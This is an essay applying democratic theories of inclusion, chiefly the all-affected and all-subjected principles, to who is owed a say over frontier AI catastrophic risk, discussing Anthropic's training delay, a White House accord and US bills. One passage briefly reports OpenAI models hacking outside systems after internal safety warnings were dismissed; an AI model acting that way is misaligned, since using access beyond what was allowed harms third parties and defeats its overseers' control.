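# The all-affected principle and who is owed a say over frontier AI risk

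## Who decides about frontier AI risk today, and what is the dispute about?

The all-affected principle is the view in democratic theory that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Theorists have developed it and its rivals largely through cases such as secession, migration and local referendums. Frontier AI raises the same issue on a larger scale, because a few companies and governments make decisions about it that could harm or kill people in every country, most of whom have no say in them.

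### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At the end of 2026, the leading developers are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that frontier AI could do serious harm if somebody misused a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or if developers lost control of a model.

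Many people who build or study frontier AI take the danger seriously. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic also warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu (2026) summarises in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

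The signatories gave no probability. In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley said that Amodei has repeatedly put "P(DOOM)", forum shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at around 15–25 per cent. The figure is second-hand and the shorthand has no agreed definition, so it is at most a rough guide to how seriously Amodei takes the risk.

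Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about what those choices are. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and therefore probably an international agreement. Both think the risk depends on human decisions, which is why a say in them is worth having. If choices about testing, security and speed raise or lower the danger, the people who make them are setting the level of risk for everyone else.

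### Who takes the decisions in December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the model's learned numbers, which a thief could copy and run). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend it if needed. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

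Amodei describes these steps as "voluntary and unilateral". Rival companies, legislators and the public had no part in them, and the public learned of the delay only after it had begun. Outsiders have little means of checking what the delay amounts to. Another LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the delay for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Dearnaley, more sympathetic, used illustrative numbers to explain why a company in Anthropic's position would slow down but not stop alone. If AI had an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic moving quickly, and only 60 per cent with anyone else doing so, dropping out would be a bad bet. That reasoning may be sound, but the company is betting on everyone's behalf, using its own estimate of the odds.

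Real influence within a company may also be limited to a few people. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The US government's main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". Congress, other governments and Chinese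 developers did not sign it.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This brings outsiders into the companies, but on the companies' terms. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang 2026) makes a similar complaint about the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit. It argues that a rival government has little reason to trust the evaluators' findings, because the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds they apply.

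Congress has not yet legislated on frontier AI risk. As of 4 December 2026 it had three serious proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test the models | What the developer would face |
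|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licensing regime, with approval necessary before release |
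| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues regard the SAFE AI Act as the strongest proposal, but most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take 18 months to come into effect. They also say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the executive branch is now involved in model releases without a statute.

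Members of Congress drafted these texts, and American voters choose the members. Companies and advocacy groups also try to influence legislation. Anthropic sent lawmakers its own draft of a federal bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a range of other organisations wrote to the Senate asking that the government, not companies, set binding safety standards.

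Foreign publics (people who are neither citizens nor residents of the state where a decision is taken) have no vote and no representative in any of this. The language of the American debate reflects this. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, said that it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The signatories of the letter to the Senate wrote of risks to humanity but described what was at stake as "our national security and the future of American communities". A law that prevented human extinction would protect people in Nairobi as well as in Ohio, but people in Nairobi would have to live with whatever balance between safety and speed American legislators thought right for their own voters.

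The same is true of decisions in China. Landemore and Tang argue that the American and Chinese governments have the greatest capacity to shape the race, and that each fears handing the other an advantage if it slows down first. American companies and officials cite the Chinese threat as their main argument against binding rules at home. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But even a full agreement between the two governments would leave out the people of every other country.

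### The boundary problem

Whether this exclusion is a fault depends on who ought to take part. Democratic theorists call the people with a right to take part in a democratic decision the demos, and they call the question of who belongs to it the boundary problem.

A democracy cannot settle this by voting alone, because someone must first decide who may vote. Suppose the United States held a referendum on whether foreigners should have a say in licensing frontier models. If the organisers let only American citizens vote, they would be assuming, for that vote, the restriction in dispute, and if they let everyone in the world vote, they would be assuming the opposite. An earlier referendum on who may vote in this one would raise the same problem, and so on without end.

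The political theorist Frederick Whelan set out the problem in a 1983 article, which Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, calls pioneering. Whelan concluded that democracy, as a method by which a group governs itself, cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". He thought recognising this limit might temper some excessive claims that democracy is the sole foundation of legitimate government. Robert Dahl, another democratic theorist, also doubted that democratic ideas could give a definite answer. In 1970 he had complained that the great philosophers of democracy almost entirely neglected the question.

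The usual definitions of democracy do little to settle who should decide about frontier AI risk. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a system in which individuals acquire the power to decide by competing for the people's vote, but Arrhenius points out that this leaves open who the people are. The US Congress could meet Schumpeter's definition and still be the wrong body to decide on a risk to the whole world. Arrhenius also shows that this problem arises in practice. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement by referendum, while the government in London acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, and an Irish nationalist would have thought that boundary arbitrary, though both could be sincere democrats. Only city residents could vote in Stockholm's referendum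 on a congestion charge, and many people objected that regular commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too.

Arrhenius does not share Whelan's pessimism. He distinguishes democracy as a decision method, such as majority voting, from democracy as a normative ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. A method needs a group before it can be applied, but people can use an ideal to compare possible groups and argue about which is right. If this is correct, the circularity means that no vote can settle the boundaries of the demos, but a reasoned answer may still be possible.

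### Three answers, and three questions about any decision

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, identifies three main answers in the literature:

- The all-affected principle: everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.
- The all-subjected principle: everyone subjected to an authority's rules or coercion should have a say in them.
- The affinity principle: a say belongs to those who share national, social or cultural ties.

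Valentini formulates each principle to cover "all and only" the people it names, so each also gives a reason to exclude everyone else. Most theorists favour the all-affected or the all-subjected principle, and Valentini notes that both would extend democracy beyond the state to varying degrees. The affinity principle has fewer defenders, but it is the closest to how decisions about AI are made now, with each nation's institutions answering to its own members.

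Valentini doubts that any of them can serve as a general solution. In her view, democracy is a family of institutions with universal suffrage, free elections and broadly majoritarian voting. People have reason to adopt these institutions, she argues, only because they serve values such as equality, self-determination, peace and security in the right circumstances. She would therefore ask which distribution of power best serves those values in a given case, rather than which is most democratic. Arrhenius, by contrast, thinks democracy can itself be the ideal against which to measure a distribution of power.

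She also separates the questions of who should make a decision, how they should make it (by what process, and taking what into account), and what they should decide. In her example of a university appointment, the whole department might choose, or a committee, perhaps with outside experts. Whoever chooses should weigh the candidates' strengths and weaknesses carefully. The right decision is to appoint the best candidate, but even a well-composed committee that deliberates properly can choose the wrong person.

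The distinction between what is decided, who decides and how they decide helps sort the objections to Anthropic's delay and to the rules around it. Lifland, who wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, objects mainly to what the company decided. The groups that wrote to the Senate object to who decides, since they want government to set the standards. A person abroad might ask for a vote, which concerns who decides, or might ask only that American decision-makers give her survival due weight, which concerns how they decide. Valentini thinks the all-affected principle is more plausible as a guide to how decisions should be made than to who should make them. This matters because a duty to consider people's interests is far easier to meet than a duty to let them decide.

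People disagree about whether exposure to a risk is enough to make someone affected by a decision, or subjected to those who make it, and whether a threat of extinction gives everyone an equal claim to a say. Nations may reply that their AI policy is their own affair, and companies may reply that they owe outsiders nothing beyond obeying the law. If outsiders have a claim, it could be to consultation, a vote, a veto or compensation. Supporters of the claim also have to show that the world's population could exercise it, through global citizens' assemblies or representation inside national institutions.

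## Does the all-affected principle give everyone on Earth a say?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. A decision about frontier AI could kill people in every country, so the principle seems to give them all a claim to influence it. Whether they have that claim depends on what counts as being affected, and on whether being affected gives anyone a right to take part.

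### From Roman law to Dahl

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, under which whatever affects everyone in the same way must have everyone's approval. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, adds that this was a rule of private law and entered democratic theory only in the last few decades. Read literally, the Roman rule gives each person a veto, while the modern principle requires only that each affected person have some influence.

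Many scholars credit the modern version of the principle to Robert Dahl. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), he proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, and he saw it in slogans such as "No taxation without representation".

He also saw that the principle might give a resident a vote on schooling but not on zoning, or the reverse, because these decisions affect residents of the same city differently. If influence should follow effects, people who pay more tax might deserve more influence. A friend in Latin America had also told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in US elections, because American politics was "bound to have profound consequences for his country".

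Fung and Gray explain why the friend's remark still puzzles theorists. Acting on it would add billions of people to the American electorate and dilute the votes of US citizens. Yet American military, economic and environmental policies have harmed many people abroad, who have good cause to complain. Frontier AI strengthens their complaint, because the possible harm now includes the death of everyone in the friend's country.

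### Goodin's argument for a global franchise

In a 2007 article the political theorist Robert Goodin accepted the conclusion that had troubled Dahl. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, reconstructs the argument, which starts from a problem of timing. Suppose only the people a decision actually affects are entitled to a say, and a council must choose between an option that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. If the council takes the first option, only A had a right to vote, and if it takes the second, only B did. So nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the result is known.

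Who votes also affects the outcome. Andreas Bengtson, whose doctoral dissertation is also called *Who Should Decide?* (2020), gives the example of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear power station close to Denmark. If the Danes living nearby had helped decide where to put it and how to use it, the outcome would presumably have been different. The reading based on actual effects is therefore circular, because the right to vote depends on the outcome, which itself depends on who votes.

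Goodin solves this by including everyone the decision could affect, whichever option wins, so A and B would both vote. But somebody also chose which options to put before the council, and the council could have spent the same money on something else that affected other people. Goodin therefore extends the vote to everyone whom any possible proposal might affect. He concludes that, ideally, nearly everyone alive would vote on nearly every question, wherever it arose. He concedes that this is not feasible and asks which workable arrangements would come closest.

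Besides actual and possible effects, Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, list a third option, which is to include the people a decision will probably affect. Suppose a company trains a powerful model and only actual effects count. The danger gives nobody a claim to a say if no catastrophe follows, and if the model kills everyone, nobody is left to press the claim they all had. Counting only actual effects is therefore useless for a risk of this kind, because it settles who had a claim only after the outcome.

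However, the case for giving everyone a say over frontier AI does not depend on the most controversial step in Goodin's argument. Suppose the only options are to start a training run now or not to start it. If starting it could cause human extinction, this choice alone could affect everyone alive. A critic can reject the idea that everyone should vote on everything and still accept that this decision concerns the whole world.

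### Everyone voting on everything

Lagerspetz considers Goodin's reading the only coherent one but thinks it defeats the purpose of the principle. Theorists wanted a rule for drawing boundaries between decision-making bodies, and Goodin's ideal has no boundaries. Any workable arrangement needs them, so the reasons for where to draw them must come from something other than the principle.

Arrhenius, who distinguishes democracy as an ideal from democracy as a decision method, offers a partial defence in an earlier paper, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. He responds to Dahl's related worry that the principle requires a new decision-making unit for every different set of affected people. Arrhenius replies that this would rule out the principle as a practical procedure, but not as an ideal. Utilitarians, who think we should maximise well-being, cannot calculate the effects of every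 act, so they rely on rules of thumb. Similarly, democrats can use the principle to judge which feasible institution comes closest to it.

Lagerspetz answers that utilitarians can measure closeness to their ideal by a single quantity, but the all-affected principle provides no such measure. Even if the whole world cannot vote, a national vote is not necessarily the next best thing, because the reasons against a global vote may also count against a national one. On AI risk, for example, a referendum of all Americans would include hundreds of millions of the people at risk, all from one country. A random sample of a thousand people from the whole world would include far fewer, but everyone on Earth would have an equal chance of being chosen. The principle does not settle which is closer to a decision by humanity.

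Lagerspetz also objects to including people whom a decision does not affect. Goodin thinks that if a decision affects a thousand people and a million others also vote on it, the extra votes are harmless, because voters with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters act on prejudice, mistaken beliefs and a wish to run other people's lives.

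The votes would also rarely cancel exactly, even on Goodin's own assumption. If each of the million voted by coin toss, the gap between their yes and no votes would have a standard deviation of 1,000. A thousand affected people who all voted the same way would then lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the larger side would lose about four times in ten.

If a decision puts everyone at risk, nobody is unaffected, so the worry about the unaffected majority disappears. The problem of approximation remains, and it is more serious for anyone designing an institution.

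### Goodin's extra tier of government

Goodin later described what might replace territorial electorates. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), a chapter in a book edited by Fung and Gray, he asks why neighbours should govern themselves together. He answers that they usually interact more often, more deeply, on more matters and with greater certainty than strangers do. They therefore care what their neighbours do, and standing rules are more efficient for them than bargaining over every dispute.

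Nearness matters only as a sign of these features. Goodin imagines Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival as a place where nothing the authorities did affected anyone abroad, and where an electorate of everyone living there would have satisfied all the rival principles at once. With globalisation, nearness is no longer a reliable sign. States now harm people at great distances, and they claim the right to punish foreigners for acts committed abroad, such as counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism.

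Goodin's remedy is an additional tier of government with limited authority. Everyone whom a foreign state affects or subjects to its laws would vote for the new tier's representatives. Local electorates would still decide local matters, and individual rights would limit the new tier as they limit existing governments. This greatly narrows his 2007 conclusion, since people would vote globally only on matters that cross borders.

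The proposal fits AI risk imperfectly. Goodin defends giving each person one vote because he assumes the new tier would handle many different matters, so people with little at stake in one would have more at stake in another. A body that dealt only with frontier AI would lack that balance, and he suggests that special-purpose bodies may need to weight votes by how much each person has at stake.

Goodin's four features fit no better. A catastrophe would be an extremely deep interaction between a developer and a stranger abroad, but it could happen only once, and its likelihood is disputed. Goodin allows for such cases, observing that a single, unlikely meeting with an oncologist can matter more to a person than years of contact with the neighbours. If depth alone can outweigh the other features, the danger of extinction is a strong candidate for a case where it does. But the argument then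 rests on the size of the possible harm, and the daily interactions Goodin describes add little to it.

### Six choices, applied to a training run

Goodin's version is one of many. Fung and Gray identify six ways in which versions of the principle differ. The table applies each of them to a company's decision to start a large training run.

| What varies | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
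| Whose decisions count | Governments' only, so outsiders could claim a say in whether the state allows the run | Companies' too, so outsiders could claim a say in the company's own choice |
| Which decisions count | The formal approval of the run | Also the earlier choices that made it possible, such as who received the money and chips |
| What influence consists of | Decision-makers must review the effects on outsiders | Outsiders speak, organise or vote |
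| How influence is shared | Equally, among everyone above some threshold of risk | In proportion to what each person has at stake |
| What counts as being affected | Serious harm, or a risk of it, to vital interests | Any possible effect on any interest, including jobs and electricity bills |
| What role the principle plays | An alarm that prompts an inquiry | The foundation of legitimate decision-making |

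These choices are largely independent, so two people who both endorse the principle may want very different things. Dahl's and Goodin's versions apply to governments, so under them a person in Kenya would have no direct claim against an American developer. She might have one against the US government, which could stop the run, because allowing it is one of that government's options. Most of the other contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend the principle to companies and other organisations.

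Some writers already apply a broad version of the principle to AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes that every individual and community affected by AI systems is entitled to help shape and govern them, in fields such as healthcare, education and urban planning. The human rights organisation IHRB complains in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) that people affected by AI decisions lack meaningful influence over them, citing local resistance to data centres among its examples. Such claims come from people concerned with a particular hospital, school or building site, and they vary from place to place, whereas catastrophic risk reaches everyone, including people who never use AI.

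Warren's version is narrower, covering only effects on people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. It ignores trivial effects, such as missing a film because the cinema was full. It is also more flexible about influence, which may take the form of a vote, public argument, protest, legal standing or representation by advocacy groups. Warren adds that where no institution can answer for a harmful pattern of effects, people should create one. He describes the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction.

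The political theorist David Held proposed tests, quoted in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, that could also narrow who gets a say. They consider how widely a problem extends, how intensely it affects people, and whether lower levels of government could deal with it just as well. Extinction would pass the tests of extent and intensity more clearly than almost anything else a government or company could cause. It is less clear whether national governments could control the danger by themselves, particularly if each fears falling behind the others.

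### Rejected suitors and job candidates

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the all-affected principle. A person's choice of spouse may deeply affect the rejected suitors, but they have no right to take part in it. Valentini adds in *Who Should Decide?* that a university's choice of lecturer greatly affects the candidates, but letting them help choose would be absurd.

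Defenders of the principle usually reply that it applies only within the limits of individual and group rights. Goodin similarly holds that the principle identifies who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, and that other principles identify which matters those are. The choice of a spouse, for example, should not go to a vote.

Valentini does not think this saves the principle. Even with the candidates excluded, the principle would favour a vote of the whole department, although a committee may be just as reasonable, depending on the department's size and how well its members get on. When the principle gives the right answer, it only happens to match the answer that other values support.

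These examples are much less persuasive when a decision could kill people. The rejected suitor had no right to the marriage, but a person who dies in a catastrophe had a right to her life. Stilz (2024) argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that Harvard may choose among applicants without giving them a say, as long as it stays within the limits of justice, which rule out racial discrimination, for example. Exposing strangers to a serious chance of death would be much harder to reconcile with those limits. If the danger is real, an organisation's freedom to run its own affairs is therefore a weak reason to deny those strangers a say.

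The comparison leaves a difficulty for the principle, because the right to life seems to explain the difference better than being affected does. If so, foreigners may need protection more than participation. Stilz argues, in Fung and Gray's summary, that democratic procedures do not reliably protect important interests, because a minority may lack the votes. A global majority could approve a reckless training run against the wishes of two billion people, who would be no safer for having voted.

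One reply is that a right to life does not by itself settle how much risk is acceptable, since a ban on every activity with some chance of killing a stranger would end driving and flying. Someone has to set the level, and reasonable people will disagree about how to balance the danger against benefits such as new medicines. Bengtson argues that the reasons behind the all-affected principle apply to people who stand to gain as well as those who stand to lose. If he is right, patients who hope for a cure have a claim to be heard on whether to pause AI development, as do people who fear a catastrophe.

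Valentini's broader case against any general principle rests partly on her own experience. As an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016, she could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the US presidential election. Her exclusion from the Brexit vote troubled her more, although she thought the American result mattered more, even for her, because she could leave Britain but nobody could escape the effects of a Trump presidency.

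If being affected were what counted, her reactions should have been the other way round. She gives two other reasons for them. First, Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas letting the whole world vote in American elections would be wholly impractical. Second, the referendum threatened to change the terms on which she had moved to Britain.

Her explanation is plausible for those two votes, but her grievance may have depended more on what she expected than on what she was owed. She had reason to expect something from Britain but no reason to expect a vote in the United States. People who have never had any influence over a foreign power may feel little grievance at being left out and still have a good claim to a say. Her point about feasibility is harder to answer. If no one could organise a global vote on a training run, the lack of one wrongs nobody, though, as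 Valentini accepts, decision-makers should still take foreigners' interests into account.

### Does being affected ground a right to a say?

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, ask a question that theorists had largely neglected: why should the fact that a decision affects a person give her a right to help make it? Bengtson's dissertation summarises their answer. They find three possible grounds. Inclusion might give people the opportunity to protect their interests, it might make them self-governing, or it might maximise well-being. Each argument has the same structure, and in the case of self-government it runs as follows:

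1. If a democratic decision affects a person's interests, she is self-governing if and only if she is included in making it.
2. She is entitled to be self-governing.
3. So she is entitled to be included.

Bengtson disputes the first premise. Someone can vote with no intention of accepting the result, and the vote does not make that person self-governing. Inclusion can even reduce self-government, because when a matter becomes subject to collective decision, each member loses a large share of control over his own life and gains only a tiny share of control over millions of others. The group as a whole would still govern itself without any one member's vote, so the argument cannot show why that particular member must have one.

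The objection about losing control has little force against a say over catastrophic risk, because most people now have no control over how much danger frontier AI poses to them. But each person would still gain very little. One vote among several billion, or one entry in a lottery for seats in an assembly, would do almost nothing to protect the person who holds it.

Humanity could govern itself without any one person's participation, but not without the roughly 95 per cent of people who live outside the United States. So even if the argument about the group defeats an individual's claim to a vote, it does not show that a whole people may be left out. That is a reason to think of a say more as representation for foreign publics than as ballots for individuals.

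Interest protection is harder to use as a justification in this case than it first appears. Arrhenius imagines that the US government must choose between testing a nuclear weapon over Nevada, where the fallout would harm only Americans, and testing it near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. American voters choose the border. Mexicans plainly need influence over that decision, because their interests are opposed to the voters' interests.

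Extinction is different because it would also kill American voters, whose interest in survival gives foreigners some protection. But Americans may get more of the profits and military advantages of fast development, and so accept more danger than others would. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could also hit poorer countries much harder than the developer's home country.

Bengtson instead proposes basing membership on the idea that democracy is valuable because it helps people relate to one another as equals. A say would then belong to people who stand in a social relationship, which he thinks requires that they can communicate and adjust their conduct to one another. This excludes future generations, even though extinction would prevent them from ever existing. It could in principle include people in different countries, but Bengtson does not use it to argue for a global electorate.

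*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises a narrower objection, that arguments for global democracy based on economic interdependence leave unclear what is wrong with being affected. In a global economy almost everything affects almost everyone, often without anyone doing wrong. The wrong is easier to identify with catastrophic risk, where some people are putting others in danger of death without asking them.

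### When the size of the risk is in dispute

This description of the wrong assumes that the danger is real, and someone who thinks AI could never cause a catastrophe will deny that a training run affects foreigners in the relevant sense. The second-hand estimate of 15–25 per cent attributed to Amodei does not settle whether the danger is real. It also covers AI as a whole, and any single run contributes only part of that risk.

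Lagerspetz's more precise version of the all-affected principle gives a say to competent adults whose interests a decision is "likely" to affect significantly. A danger of 15 or even 25 per cent is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so on the estimate of a chief executive who takes the danger seriously, this version would exclude the whole world.

It makes more sense to count exposure to risk as an effect. Someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's head has done something to that person even if the chamber is empty. Fung and Gray report that Melissa Lane, another contributor to their book, takes this approach to climate change, treating a risk of harm as one way of being affected.

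If exposure to a risk counts as being affected, the principle still needs a threshold, since nearly every activity exposes someone to a tiny risk. The number of people exposed to an extinction risk is a reason to set the threshold low. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. But each person's added risk is still one in 10,000, so a version of the principle that considers each person's exposure separately may give people a weaker claim to a say than one that adds everyone's exposure together.

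People can also agree that the stakes are high while disagreeing about which option is more dangerous. Roger Dearnaley's illustrative odds of a good outcome are 80 per cent with Anthropic moving quickly and 60 per cent without it. Someone who believes those figures will want the company to continue and someone who reverses them will want it to stop, but both must accept that the choice changes everyone's prospects by 20 percentage points. Only people who think the run makes no real difference to anyone's survival can say that the danger gives outsiders no stake in it.

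That leaves the question of whose estimate should count. If the company's own estimate determines whether outsiders are affected, the company also decides who may challenge it, which is another form of Goodin's circle. Counting every possible catastrophe avoids the circle, but it would give the whole world a say in any project that someone can imagine ending in disaster.

The companies' public statements provide a stronger argument for giving foreigners a say. Executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction cannot consistently tell foreigners that the danger is too far-fetched to concern them. A sceptic may answer that these executives are wrong about the danger, and that their mistake affects no one.

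The most modest use of the principle is the easiest to defend against someone sceptical about the risk. Fung and Gray describe it as a tripwire that should prompt an investigation when a decision seems to harm people who have no influence over it. This requires only enough evidence to justify looking further, not agreement about the probability of catastrophe. The people exposed could reasonably ask to take part in the investigation, because they would suffer most of the harm if the risk were underestimated, while the company would bear much of the loss from an overestimate.

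## Is a person exposed to a risk made abroad subjected to those who make it?

Many theorists who reject the all-affected principle prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those under an authority's rules or coercion. Robert Dahl moved towards it, and by 1989 he was arguing that an association's demos should include every adult bound by its collective decisions.

By starting a training run, a company in California could raise the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a nurse in Nairobi who has never used an AI model. Nobody in California gives her orders, and she cannot escape the danger by moving. If exposure to risk counts as an effect, the all-affected principle supports her claim to a say. Whether the all-subjected principle supports it depends on what counts as subjection.

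### Why obedience might matter more than effects

The main argument for the all-subjected principle draws on the idea, which goes back to Rousseau and Kant, that people who must live under laws remain free only if they give those laws to themselves. Laws require obedience, whereas other decisions can affect people without requiring them to do anything. If the Kenyan parliament bans a drug, the nurse has to stop supplying it or face punishment. If a foreign subsidy lowers the price of Kenyan tea, her family may lose more money than any fine would cost them, but nobody has told them what to do.

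The political theorist David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, adds that a government typically issues many laws and backs them with force, and that these shape a person's life in a way that scattered effects do not. A vote gives some protection against the abuse of that power. People whose interests are merely at stake can usually demand that decision-makers give those interests due weight. They can sometimes also demand to be consulted, but they can demand a place in the deciding body only in a narrow range of cases.

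The all-subjected principle also seems to fit existing electorates better than the all-affected principle does. Foreigners who settle in a country would gain a vote there because they must obey its laws, but people living abroad would normally not.

The hardest cases for the all-subjected principle are ones in which a state gravely harms outsiders without governing them. In a paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (ed. Paul Bowman, 2022), the philosopher Vuko Andrić imagines that state A votes to wage war on state B, or to build heavy industry where the wind will carry the pollution into B's cities. B's citizens do not have to obey A, so the principle gives them no vote, which looks wrong. Andrić replies that if B had a much smaller population, A's voters would outvote B's citizens even if they had a vote, and the war would be just as wrong. He concludes that their exclusion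 cannot be what made it wrong.

On this view, the nurse's complaint is that the company endangers her, and a vote would not resolve it. But Andrić's example shows only that a vote is not enough to make the war acceptable. A person can complain both about a danger and about having no say over it. A flat ban on training runs would not resolve the second complaint, because a training run, unlike a war of aggression, may also bring benefits.

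### Subjection as coercion

Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) gives the best-known argument that subjection crosses borders. His first premise is that a democratic state must justify its coercive power to everyone it coerces, through institutions in which they can take part. His second is that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, through means such as police dogs, electric wires, detention and deportation. He concludes that no state may settle its border policy alone unless foreigners have had a part in granting it that right. He says the all-affected principle would have made his case easier, but he does not need it.

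Abizadeh singles out coercion because it undermines autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that an autonomous person needs the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion always invades this independence and sometimes damages the other two. Slaves whose masters allow them plenty of good options still lack autonomy, because they live at someone else's direction. Abizadeh also distinguishes coercive acts, such as physically holding someone back, from coercive threats to penalize disobedience.

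In training the model, the company neither uses force against the nurse nor threatens her. A catastrophe would destroy both her capacities and her options, but until it happens nobody is overriding her will, and the company is not trying to make her do anything. Abizadeh says it matters to a person's autonomy whether an agent intentionally removes her options or an unpreventable natural disaster does. An AI catastrophe would fall between the two, because people would have chosen the risk without intending the harm. On the coercion reading, therefore, a Kenyan whom the United States turns away at the border has a claim to a say in American border policy, but the nurse has no claim to a say in a decision that might kill her.

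In 2010, Miller answered Abizadeh by distinguishing coercion, which forces a person into a particular course of action, from prevention, which closes off one course and leaves others open. He argued that only coercion needs democratic justification, and that border controls are merely prevention. Abizadeh (2010) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*.

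Miller's distinction gives the nurse even less support, since nobody prevents her from doing anything either. Yet its appeal depends on the idea that someone kept out of one country can go elsewhere, and a global catastrophe leaves nowhere to go. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, another critique of Abizadeh, argues that state coercion needs democratic approval only from people who are under it involuntarily and indefinitely. The nurse's exposure fits both conditions better than a single refusal at a border does. But they would help her only if exposure counted as coercion, and on any ordinary meaning of the word it does not.

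### Subjection as being bound by law

Ludvig Beckman, a political theorist who defends the all-subjected principle, thinks coercion is the wrong test of subjection. In Bowman's collection he gives the example of a highway robber, who coerces his victims without subjecting them to any rule. A legal duty can also exist without a threat behind it. Members of a parliament must follow its legislative procedures, but they do not normally face prosecution if they fail to.

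Beckman therefore asks what makes something a law. He answers that it must be a rule of conduct, that further rules must govern how people make and change it, and that some body must have the authority to settle what it requires. States have rules that meet this test, but so do housing associations, trade unions and business corporations. Anyone bound by such rules has a presumptive claim to take part in making them.

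This reading is broad enough to cover rules made by AI companies. A developer's internal safety rules bind its engineers, so the engineers would have a claim to help write them. If the nurse opened an account with the company, its terms of use would bind her, and she might have a claim to a say in them. But starting a training run does not lay down a rule for anyone outside the company, so Beckman's reading gives her no claim to a say in whether the company builds a dangerous chatbot.

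Looking instead to the laws that govern training runs does not help, as Goodin and Arrhenius show in the same collection. If only those whom a law binds may vote on it, polluters may vote on a pollution law but the people who drink the water may not. Goodin and Arrhenius call this a serious embarrassment for the principle.

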